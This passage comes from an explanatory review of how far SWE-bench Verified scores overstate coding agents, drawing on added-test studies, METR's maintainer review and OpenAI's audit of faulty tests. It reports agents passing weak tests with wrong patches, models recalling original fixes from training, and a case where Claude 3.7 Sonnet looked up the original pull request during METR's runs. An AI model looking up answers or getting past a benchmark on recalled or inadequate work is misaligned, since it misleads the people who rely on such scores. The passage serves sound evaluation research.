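One mutant concerns Astropy, a library for astronomers, and a file format in which the word "NO" marks a missing value. The issue asked for a reader that treats capital and small letters the same. The reference fix accepts any capitalization of the word, while the mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". The mutant passed because the existing tests used only "NO" and "no". An agent could easily make the same mistake.

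The team tried the new tests on patches by the 30 best agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. In 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%), the tests rejected at least one patch that had passed before. They rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches, or 19.8%. The top agent, TRAE with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The average score fell by 14.6 points. The first round of tests, which was the simplest step, accounted for 10.3 points of that drop, the tests for missed lines for another point, and the mutants for about three. The process cost about $1,250 for the 500 tasks.

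On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, so harder tasks do not necessarily come with stronger tests. But the sample contained only tasks that at least one agent had solved, so the fall is larger than it would be on the whole benchmark.

The 30 agents had originally scored within nine points of each other, so even modest corrections changed their ranking. The team also tested 29 models that worked only through a command line. Their original scores ranged from 8% to 74.4%, and none moved more than three places. Weak tests can therefore put models with similar scores in the wrong order, but they have little effect on the order of models whose scores are far apart.

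Some of the rejected patches are plainly wrong. One patch to Sphinx, a tool that produces documentation from code, turned `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is not valid Python.

### The password in django-10973

Other rejections are harder to judge, including the opening example in the SWE-ABS paper. In the task django-10973, the agent had to change how Django starts psql, the command-line program for PostgreSQL databases. The new code should call Python's `subprocess.run` and pass the database password in PGPASSWORD, an environment variable (a named piece of text that one program passes to another).

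The reference fix sets it with this line:

`subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)`

Many agents wrote a shorter one:

`env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd`

The call to `str()` turns the password into text. The original test uses the password `'secret'`, which is already text, so both patches pass. But if someone enters the password 123456 in Django's settings without quotation marks, Python treats it as a number. The reference fix converts the number to text and psql starts, while the shorter line causes an error because Python accepts only text in environment variables. SWE-ABS added a test with a numeric password, and 25 patches that had passed the original tests failed it.

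Yu, Cao and colleagues consider all 25 patches wrong because they ignore a requirement of the function they call. A careful programmer might well add the conversion, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, does not mention passwords that are not text, and a maintainer could regard the conversion as a useful precaution rather than part of the task. The large number of patches supports either view, since the agents may share a careless habit, or most competent readers of the issue may not think the conversion necessary. It would help to know whether numeric passwords worked before the change. If they did, the 25 patches broke something; otherwise, the new test requires an improvement that nobody had requested.

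### Why the estimates differ

The highest estimate comes from Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, which mainly studies whether agents can write code together with a mathematical proof that it is correct. For comparison, they had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 attempt all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in the usual way, and its patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. A second model, acting as an adversarial auditor, then wrote new tests for each passing patch and overturned the result if the patch failed a test that the reference fix passed. This lowered the pass rate to 58.2%. The auditor overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%. Ma and colleagues describe the drop of 26.8 percentage points as a share of the passing patches, but it is a share of all 500 tasks.

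The following estimates all concern SWE-bench Verified.

| Study | Passing patches | What counted as wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's tests, rerun by Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 | Fails a new test | 1.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | Fails an existing test elsewhere in the project | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877, estimated from a sample | Clearly wrong on inspection, or fails an existing test | 11.0% |
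| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 | Fails a new test | 19.8% |
| Aleithan and colleagues | 112 | Looks wrong or incomplete next to the reference fix | 22.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | Behaves differently from the reference fix | 29.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | 425 | Behaves differently from the reference fix | 31.5% |

Much of the spread comes from how the studies define a wrong patch. Wang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues studied different agents, yet both found that about 30% of passing patches behave differently from the reference fix. Ma and colleagues counted all of these patches as wrong, while Wang and colleagues counted only the clear errors and arrived at 11%.

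The effort that went into the search also matters. UTBoost used GPT-4o, whereas SWE-ABS used the stronger GPT-5 and directed it with missed lines and mutants. PatchDiff and the auditor in SWE-Proof wrote tests with a particular patch in view, which makes its weaknesses easier to find. UTBoost's 1.0% is also low because the paper identified the 26 tasks with insufficient tests from errors made by 2024 agents, and later agents seem to have made fewer of those errors. In the rerun, the tests changed results in only 10 tasks.

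The effect on a score depends on a different quantity, the share of all wrong patches that the hidden tests accept. The SWE-ABS results for models that used only a command line allow a rough estimate, if we assume that a patch is wrong when it fails either the original tests or the new ones, and correct otherwise. The original tests then accepted about 8% of GPT-4o's wrong patches and 39% of Claude 4.5 Opus's. This is probably because a weak model's wrong patches often miss the problem entirely, while a strong model's tend to handle the main case and fail on an unusual one, which existing tests catch less often. Assuming a constant rate of false acceptances simplifies calculations, but it is unrealistic when two models differ greatly in ability.

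### Whether the new tests are fair

PatchDiff, SWE-ABS and the auditor in SWE-Proof all use the reference fix as their standard. If the reference fix passes a new test and an agent's patch fails it, the two behave differently. But the test may be too strict, and adding it to the benchmark would then cause correct patches to be rejected.

Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that some tests in 53 tasks depended on details of the reference fix, even though two steps of their method were supposed to remove such tests. In pytest-7205, for example, the testing tool pytest crashed while displaying a certain kind of data. The reference fix displays the data safely and happens to limit the text to 42 characters. GPT-5 wrote a test that requires this limit, although the issue does not mention one.

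The team corrected the tests in these 53 tasks before calculating the main results. Leaving the tasks out instead reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683 (15.2% of those that had passed) and the average fall in scores from 14.6 to 11.2 points. The paper reports an error rate of 10.6%, which is 53 out of 500 tasks. But the new tests changed results in only about half of the tasks, and as a share of those, the rate is closer to a fifth.

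How the mutants are made helps explain why the automatic steps missed so much. GPT-5 is instructed to write wrong patches and not to reproduce the correct behaviour, so it produces an equivalent mutant only by mistake. In the paper's example, the equivalent mutant is identical to the reference fix except for a missing comment. Such a mutant passes every test that the reference fix passes, so it can't be used to detect a test that would reject a correct solution with a different design.

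The team's other checks do not settle the question either. The three models' votes agreed with human judgement on 98 of 100 mutants, but the votes were on whether a mutant behaves like the reference fix, not whether the issue requires that behaviour. The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found mostly faulty logic (47) and incomplete fixes (35), but they assumed from the start that the patches were wrong.

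In the manual inspection, the SWE-ABS researchers classed each task's new tests as either overfitted or legitimate. The numeric password in django-10973 evidently counted as legitimate. Wang and colleagues also allowed an "undecided" verdict, which they gave to two thirds of the patches they examined. The proportion may be different for SWE-ABS, because its researchers had already removed the tests they considered unfair. But with so many undecided cases in a similar set of patches, it is unlikely that all 2,184 rejected patches are clearly wrong.

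An experiment in SWE-Proof suggests that some of the differences arise because agents lack information. Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a detailed description of the required behaviour in structured English, based on a specification that a model had written with access to the reference fix. The auditor then overturned about 18% of the passing patches, compared with 31.5% without the description. Some of this improvement may have come from reminders of things that a careful reader could have inferred from the issue. The rest probably came from information about choices that only the developers could have known about.

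### How well models judge many different patches

In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well current models write tests for patches those models have not seen. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, with an average of about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task. Twelve combinations of model and scaffold each wrote a set of tests for every task. The team ran each set on the old code, the reference fix and all the patches.

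| Model | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

In the last column, one mistake among more than a hundred patches is enough to fail a task, so the acceptance rates are more informative. GPT-5.6-sol's tests caught more incorrect patches than any other model's, but they accepted only half of the correct ones. Studies of weak tests usually count the wrong patches that a new set of tests rejects, and by that measure this model would appear to be the best at judging patches.

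SWE-ABS probably does better than these rates suggest. Its model could read the reference fix and the original tests, and had to revise any new test that the reference fix failed. In SWEPatchTest, GPT-5.6-sol's tests failed on the old code and passed with the reference fix in only 59.3% of tasks, which probably explains many of the correct patches they rejected. Lu and colleagues had also removed tasks that were easy for most models. But access to the reference fix mainly ensures that the tests accept that one fix. It can also lead a model to copy incidental details, as happened with the 42 characters in pytest.

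The labels in SWEPatchTest also have a weakness, because a patch counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests. The team tried to exclude tasks with weak or overly strict tests, first with a model and then by hand, but some disputable ones remain. One concerns Caddy, a web server that failed to start when a setting called `default_bind` listed several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's tests ignore the order, so they accept a patch that the official tests reject. They also require an error message when the list is empty, so they reject a patch that the official tests accept. The issue mentions neither the order nor an empty list, so each set of tests enforces a requirement that isn't in the issue.

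## Maintainers' review of patches that passed: the METR study

Extra tests can show that a patch behaves differently from the reference fix, but not whether the project's maintainers would have accepted it. In a study METR published in March 2026, maintainers rejected most of the AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had merged. After adjusting for that rejection rate, METR concluded that roughly half of the passing AI patches were not fit to merge.

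### How the reviews worked

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The models' test scores were similar on these 95 tasks and on the whole benchmark, so the sample does not seem unusually easy or hard.

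METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers reviewed the patch on GitHub and either accepted it or requested changes. They gave a main reason for each rejection and estimated the patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 reference fixes. The figures for the five models add up to 265 passing patches, so the 296 apparently include 31 failing patches that METR analysed separately. The maintainers knew that some patches were written by people, but not which ones. They may have guessed in some cases, because AI-written code often has a recognisable style and a maintainer might remember a fix the project had merged.

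Several models had attempted each issue, so a maintainer could see many versions of the same fix. METR spread these versions over successive rounds, with at most one patch per issue in each round, and found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient in later rounds.

METR helped the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally expect in a pull request, because nobody had asked the agents to write tests properly. METR also removed leftover debugging files from the patches.

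### Correcting for disagreement among maintainers

The maintainers accepted 68% of the reference fixes, although every one had passed a real review. Most of the rejected fixes probably came close to acceptance. On average, the maintainers judged the reference fixes to be 90% of the way to a mergeable patch, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. Maintainers can disagree about the final details of a change, and a project's standards can shift over the years.

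If a model's patches were all as good as the reference fixes, the maintainers would therefore accept about 68% of them. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose a model passes the tests on 70% of tasks and maintainers accept its patches on 34%. Its corrected acceptance rate is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. The test score needs no correction because all the reference fixes pass the tests, so the gap between the two measures shrinks from 36 points to 20.

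This is Rogan and Gladen's correction with r = 0.32 and a = 0. It assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one, though real maintainers do accept some. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds that a merged pull request later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. A later fix doesn't prove that the merge was a mistake, but the difference suggests that METR's corrected rates for the models are, if anything, slightly too high.

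The 68% is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 patches. From sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. But sampling error cannot explain the whole gap, because the true acceptance rate for human patches would then have to be below 40%.

### How many passing patches the maintainers accepted

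After the correction, the models' merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The gap was 34.9 points before the correction.

The models passed the tests on about 56% of the 95 tasks, so an uncorrected gap of 34.9 points means the maintainers accepted patches on about 21% of tasks, or nearly two in five of the patches that passed. Dividing that share by 0.68 raises it to about 55%, in line with METR's summary that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

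Some of the rejected patches were almost ready to merge. When METR counted as mergeable every passing patch that was more than 80% of the way there, the uncorrected gap fell by about a third, from 34.9 points to 23.8.

The corrected gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so their larger gaps could reflect the strictness of either the project or that reviewer.

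METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, at which the model is expected to succeed in 50% of attempts.

| Model | Passing patches | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
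| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These horizons are much rougher estimates than the merge rates, because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks and METR had to extrapolate beyond the data. The maintainers' column also appears to use their decisions without the correction for noise, which would make the contrast look larger. We can reasonably conclude that horizons based on the tests are much longer than those based on the maintainers' decisions, but not that the ratio is exactly six or seven.

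### Which rejections count against the tests

A rejection shows a fault in the hidden tests only if it concerns something they were supposed to check.

| Main reason for rejection | What it covers | Is it a fault in the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch does not resolve the issue, or has bugs | Yes, the tests accepted a wrong patch |
| Damage to other code | The patch breaks something unrelated | Yes, the tests missed the damage |
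| Code quality | The code is wordy or ignores the project's conventions | No, the tests check only behaviour |

METR also had a small category for rejections with no recorded reason. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to problems with core functionality. Those rejections support the finding from extra tests that some passing patches are wrong.

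The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in core functionality. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker in this area than the Anthropic models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks, so the test scores alone don't show this difference.

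The 24.2-point gap includes all these reasons. It is a fair estimate of the error in reading a test score as the share of issues for which an agent writes a mergeable patch, but it overestimates the error in reading the score as the share of issues resolved, because a clumsy patch can still fix the bug.

The line between the categories also depends on the maintainers' judgement. They could not run the project's tests or automatic style checks, because METR could not keep these tools working on such old versions of the code. METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader, but they had to find any remaining bugs largely by reading. Knowing the project helps, but careful reviewers can still disagree with a test. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) reviewed 60 Django patches that had failed the SWE-ABS tests and cleared 8 of them, 7 because the test required a detail that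 the issue did not specify. It also found faults in 3 of 30 patches that had passed.

### Patches that had failed the tests

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the hidden tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues. They accepted a failed patch for one of the 27 issues (3.7%). Allowing for the tests wrongly rejecting patches at this rate hardly changed the main results.

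The sample is small and consists of patches from a pilot and a later check, not a random draw. With one case in 27, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%.

The result is also weaker evidence about overly strict tests than it first appears. A maintainer may reject a patch that fixes the bug but is poorly written, and these maintainers rejected more than three in five of the patches that passed. If they were equally demanding with failed patches, and three of the 27 issues had a patch that behaved correctly, they would have accepted about one of those three patches. METR used the check to estimate how many mergeable patches the tests reject, and the result supports that use. It does not show how many correct patches the tests reject, so it does not contradict OpenAI's report of faults in 59.4% of 138 often-failed tasks.

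### Whether the gap is growing

METR also found that from mid-2024 to late 2025, corrected merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. Without the correction, the difference was 15.5 points a year. Together, these figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and corrected merge rates by about 18.

METR rightly regards this as only suggestive. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The trend is also based on only five models. Without GPT-5, which did not lead the benchmark when it came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores, the opposite of the overall trend, although that result is noisy too.

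The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a bolder conclusion from the same merge rates: that models had not become better at programming for more than a year. It fitted three patterns to part of the data and tested how well each predicted the rest. A flat line predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step up and 0.0129 for a steadily rising line.

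There are too few data to show that merge rates are flat. The flat line typically misses by about 10 percentage points and the rising line by about 11, a trivial difference. With only five models, a flat line can easily have the smaller error even if merge rates are rising, because a sloping line is more prone to fitting chance variation. The models also differ in more than their release date. GPT-5's poor code quality pulls down the later part of the line and may reflect how OpenAI trained that one model.

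### First drafts and finished work

METR does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and received no comments, whereas human developers usually revise a pull request after review. The study therefore compared agents' first drafts with finished reference fixes, which had often been revised. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the code quality problems.

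It lists other limits too. The study covers one benchmark and one scaffold, and the issues are old. If the maintainers accepted some reference fixes because they recognised them, the 68% is too high and the corrected gap is too large. Open-source projects may also change their standards as AI agents write and review more of the code.

### METR's earlier comparison on harder tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had made a similar comparison the previous August. It used 18 issues, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, a Python testing library. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to fix each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. Their changes averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 for the reference fixes in the later study.

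Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working in a simple scaffold, passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR excluded several runs in which the model found the original pull request on GitHub. METR's own staff then reviewed one run for each of 15 tasks, looking for five kinds of problem.

| Problem | Of 11 patches that failed the tests | Of 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
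| Too few tests | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting or similar faults | 8 | 3 |
| Other faults in code quality | 7 | 2 |

None of the 15 patches was ready to merge, and each had at least three of the five problems. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to finish a patch, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. A patch that needs 26 minutes of repair still completes much of a task that took a maintainer 1.3 hours.

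One of the passing patches added a stdlib-js function that cuts text without splitting an emoji in two. The developers had written 26 test cases for it, and METR found that the agent's function behaved like theirs. But the agent wrote its own code to count characters when the project already had a function for that, added unnecessary input checks, and didn't include adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that the patch would take 15 minutes to fix.

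Another function, `forEach`, runs code on every item in a list. The agent's version also returns the list, while the developers' version returns nothing, and the two treat gaps in the list differently. The issue doesn't specify either behaviour, and the tests don't check them. METR accepted the agent's core code here, but an auditor who used the reference fix as the standard might have called it wrong.

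The comparison has clear weaknesses. The reviewers did not maintain the projects, knew that an AI had written the patches, and did not review any human patches to see how many they would reject. They accepted none of the 15 patches, but with so small a sample, the true share of mergeable patches could still be up to about a fifth. Both projects are also large and have unusually high standards.

The study is a modest test of whether better instructions would close the gap. METR had told this agent to run any formatting checks the project provided, yet three of the four passing patches still had formatting faults. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably.

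### Evidence on newer models

The newest model in the maintainer study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers its work from March to June, does not include a repeat of the study, and no other group appears to have published one. Benchmarks with grading written for the purpose, such as FrontierCode, are another way to examine newer models.

Joel Becker, one of the study's four authors, expects the gap to matter less over time. According to The Decoder, he argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall soon disappears. His argument assumes that models get better at writing mergeable patches as their other abilities improve, and the study covers too few models, only five, to establish that.

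*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, but it assesses patches with software instead of maintainers. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 4, and DeepSeek V3.2 with DeepSeek R1, on SWE-bench Lite. The newer models solved more tasks. On tasks that both models in a pair had solved, two programs that scan code for likely faults and poor structure found no consistent improvement in the newer models' patches.

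That comparison had little chance of finding one. CodeQL, one of the programs, gave the two Claude models' patches the same result on 66 of the 71 tasks that both models solved. It also reported that 50.5% of the human reference fixes left the code with more problems than before, compared with 5.3% to 14.8% of the models' patches. Maintainers had merged all those human fixes, so CodeQL evidently measures something different from what they look for.

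In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) writes that within the past year AI-written fixes to his terminal software went from wrong or superficial to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". He estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives for it now involve AI. This is one person's impression of one project, and the people who send him patches may have corrected the AI's work or discarded its worst attempts, whereas METR's maintainers saw what the agents produced on their own.

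## OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified: strict tests and remembered fixes

In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined tasks in SWE-bench Verified that a strong model kept failing, whereas METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the tests. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to the limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark. It found many tests that reject correct fixes, and signs that models had seen some of the original fixes in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation.

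### The tasks that o3 kept failing

OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and when any of them reported a fault, another team checked it. OpenAI counted faults that made a task extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

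| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation ("narrow") | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the statement does not mention ("wide") | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

All 82 tasks had passed OpenAI's screening in 2024, when raters had to imagine how a correct patch might fail. By 2026 there were thousands of real attempts, so reviewers could look at sensible patches that failed and see which tests were responsible.

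OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes. Pylint includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a project. In the task pylint-4551, a user complained that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes programmers write to state what kind of value a variable holds. In the user's example, a parameter `a` had the hint `str`, and the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

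The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue, and their test file imports it by that name. A correct fix that uses a different name therefore fails, as in the attrs task with `to_bool`. SWE-bench's filter for import errors should have removed the task, but evidently didn't.

Sympy-18199 is the example of a wide test. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds a number x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the issue, it misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should find 0, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17. A developer can fix this by adding a check for that case.

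But the original pull request resolved three issues, and the task statement contains only one of them. The pull request also made the function work when p is not a prime number, which takes much more mathematics. For example, to find the numbers below 15 whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, a programmer would normally solve the problem for its factors, 3 and 5, and combine the answers to get 1, 4, 11 and 14. The hidden tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported bug but failed the tests for the other two.

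An agent might pass the Pylint tests by luckily guessing a name, but it can pass the SymPy tests only by doing substantial work it wasn't asked to do. Adding one sentence that names the function would make the Pylint task fair. Fixing the SymPy task would require adding the two missing issues to its statement or removing some of its tests.

### How much of the benchmark is faulty

OpenAI's audit found faults in 82 of 138 tasks, or 59.4%. That share doesn't apply to all of SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI selected the 138 tasks for having given o3 trouble, and unfair tests are one reason a model has trouble. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

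The true share may be higher. OpenAI calls its figure a minimum, and it did not review the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. o3 could have passed overly strict tests in some of those tasks because it remembered the fix or tends to make the same choices as the developers. Aggarwal and Hu's AI judges reviewed all 500 tasks and flagged 23%, a larger share than OpenAI found.

If the 82 are the only faulty tasks, 418 fair ones remain. An agent that knows only the statement and the code would score 83.6% if it solved every fair task and never guessed what an unfair test requires. The best score at the time of the audit, 80.9%, was about 14 tasks below that ceiling, so scores had little room left to rise.

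It continued anyway. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks. In June, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in their shared system card. Vals AI, an independent testing company, ran most models in the same simple scaffold, with a command line as the only tool. By September 2026, 16 models on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard had passed the ceiling and seven had reached 95%. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum.

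The last column below shows how many of the 82 faulty tasks each model must have passed even if it solved every fair one.

| Model | Score | Faulty tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 52 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 67 |

Claude Opus 5 passed at least four in five of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had considered extremely difficult or impossible. Luck can explain only some of these passes. An agent with a 50% chance of guessing what each faulty test required would pass about 41 of the tasks, and its chance of passing 67 would be negligible.

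The reviewers may have been too pessimistic. A model that has learned a project's conventions may find the expected name far more than half the time, and a very thorough one may fix related problems without being asked. Some of the 82 tasks may simply have been hard. The models may also have learned the answers in training, or an agent with internet access could have looked up the fix, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in some of METR's earlier runs. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that agents can score above 83.6% in practice.

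Difficulty no longer seems to explain the remaining failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 passed all 45 tasks that OpenAI's raters expected to take an engineer more than an hour, and its 18 failures were all on shorter ones. With so few failures, this could be chance, but a model that had reached the limit of its skill would probably fail the longer tasks more often.

### How a strict test rewards memory

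A strict test favours a model that remembers the original fix, because the test requires a detail that is in the fix but not in the statement. On SWE-bench Verified, the effect could be large. An agent that solved every fair task and remembered the necessary detail in 40 of the 82 faulty ones would score 91.6%, compared with 83.6% for an equally capable agent that remembered none.

OpenAI first noticed the problem in one of its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them was django-14725, whose tests use a new option called `edit_only`. The task statement does not explicitly ask for an option with that name, but GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that there was an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add it in version 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model was drawing on Django's release notes, which list the changes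 in each version.

A model that has never seen SWE-bench can still learn from Django's release notes how its developers solved hundreds of problems, so removing the benchmark's own files from the training data would not prevent this kind of contamination. A human expert on Django would also know about `edit_only`, and would find that knowledge useful in everyday work. It spoils the test only because the agent is supposed to write code as if the option did not exist yet.

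The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, so recall could have added at most that much on these tasks. It would have added the full 6.2 points only if GPT-5.2 would otherwise have failed all of them. OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only one, and some of the others may have been good guesses. The case also shows that a model can recall fixes and still score below the 83.6% ceiling, since Vals AI measured GPT-5.2 at 75.8%.

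### Fifteen turns of questioning

To find out how widespread recall was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, its statement, the reference fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each reply. Sometimes it wrote the opening words of the other model's answer. After every turn, a separate model judged how much new information about the task the answer had revealed and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model it was questioning, and OpenAI's staff read the examples they published.

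All three models reproduced specific details of some tasks. The published examples vary in what they prove:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier django-11099 and a request for the exact text. It described the bug, in which Django accepts usernames that end with a line break, and reproduced the fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in two search patterns. It even gave the right line numbers. This is hard to explain except by memory.
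- Claude Opus 4.5 received a short description of the Astropy task astropy-13236 and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. But the developers' fix deleted those lines. The model had reproduced the old code, which any agent can read when it starts the task, so the example shows that it knew Astropy's code and not necessarily that it had seen the fix.
- GPT-5.2 received part of the title of django-11451, which asks Django not to query the database when a username is missing. It produced the condition `if username is None or password is None`, exactly as in the reference fix. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model put the condition too early, before the code that looks for the username under another name. Sites where people log in with an email address could then reject valid users.

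The last example shows why remembering a fix does not always raise a model's score. A model can remember a line and still produce a patch that fails. It can also remember a fix it would have found anyway, and changing `$` to `\Z` is easy for a current model. Recall raises the score only on tasks the model would otherwise fail. OpenAI did not measure whether or how often recall did this, and it did not report how many tasks showed strong contamination. The questioner was also given the answers and had 15 chances to extract them, while an agent solving a task gets no such prompting.

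In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted the tasks on which models produced details they had not been given. Human experts revealed each task's statement to a model piece by piece and noted when it produced something specific that it had not yet been told. Every model tested did so on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled concrete parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes correct names of files and functions, which a programmer who knows Django well could often supply, so the 18% is the better measure of remembered fixes, though it doesn't measure how much recall raised the models' scores.

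### Remembering a fix or knowing a project

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, looked for signs that models remember SWE-bench by comparing it with similar tasks from elsewhere. They gave models an issue and the name of the project, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They report that no model did better than about 53% on issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch. The gap persisted when they left out issues that mention a file path.

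A model could do well at this just by knowing how Django organises its files. Liang and colleagues also ran a harder exercise that comes closer to testing memory of the fix. They deleted the functions that the reference fix had changed and gave the model the rest of the file, the issue and the functions' names. They measured how many of the five-token sequences in the model's answer also occurred in the fixed version (a token is a word or part of one). Claude Opus 4 had the highest overlap, and its results were as follows.

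| Source of the tasks | Overlap with the fixed code |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.9% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 28.7% |
| Newer issues in the same projects | 18.2% |
| Other popular projects | 13.9% |

Familiarity with a project should help about equally with its old and new issues, so the drop from 28.7% to 18.2% suggests that the model remembered something about the older code in particular. The difference between Verified and the rest of SWE-bench is weaker evidence, because OpenAI's screening left out many large changes, and small, simple functions are easier to reproduce without having seen them. A comparison with the faulty code is stronger evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' answers resembled the fixed functions more than the faulty ones, but on newer issues in the same projects, most of the models that Liang and colleagues tested produced answers closer to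 the faulty version.

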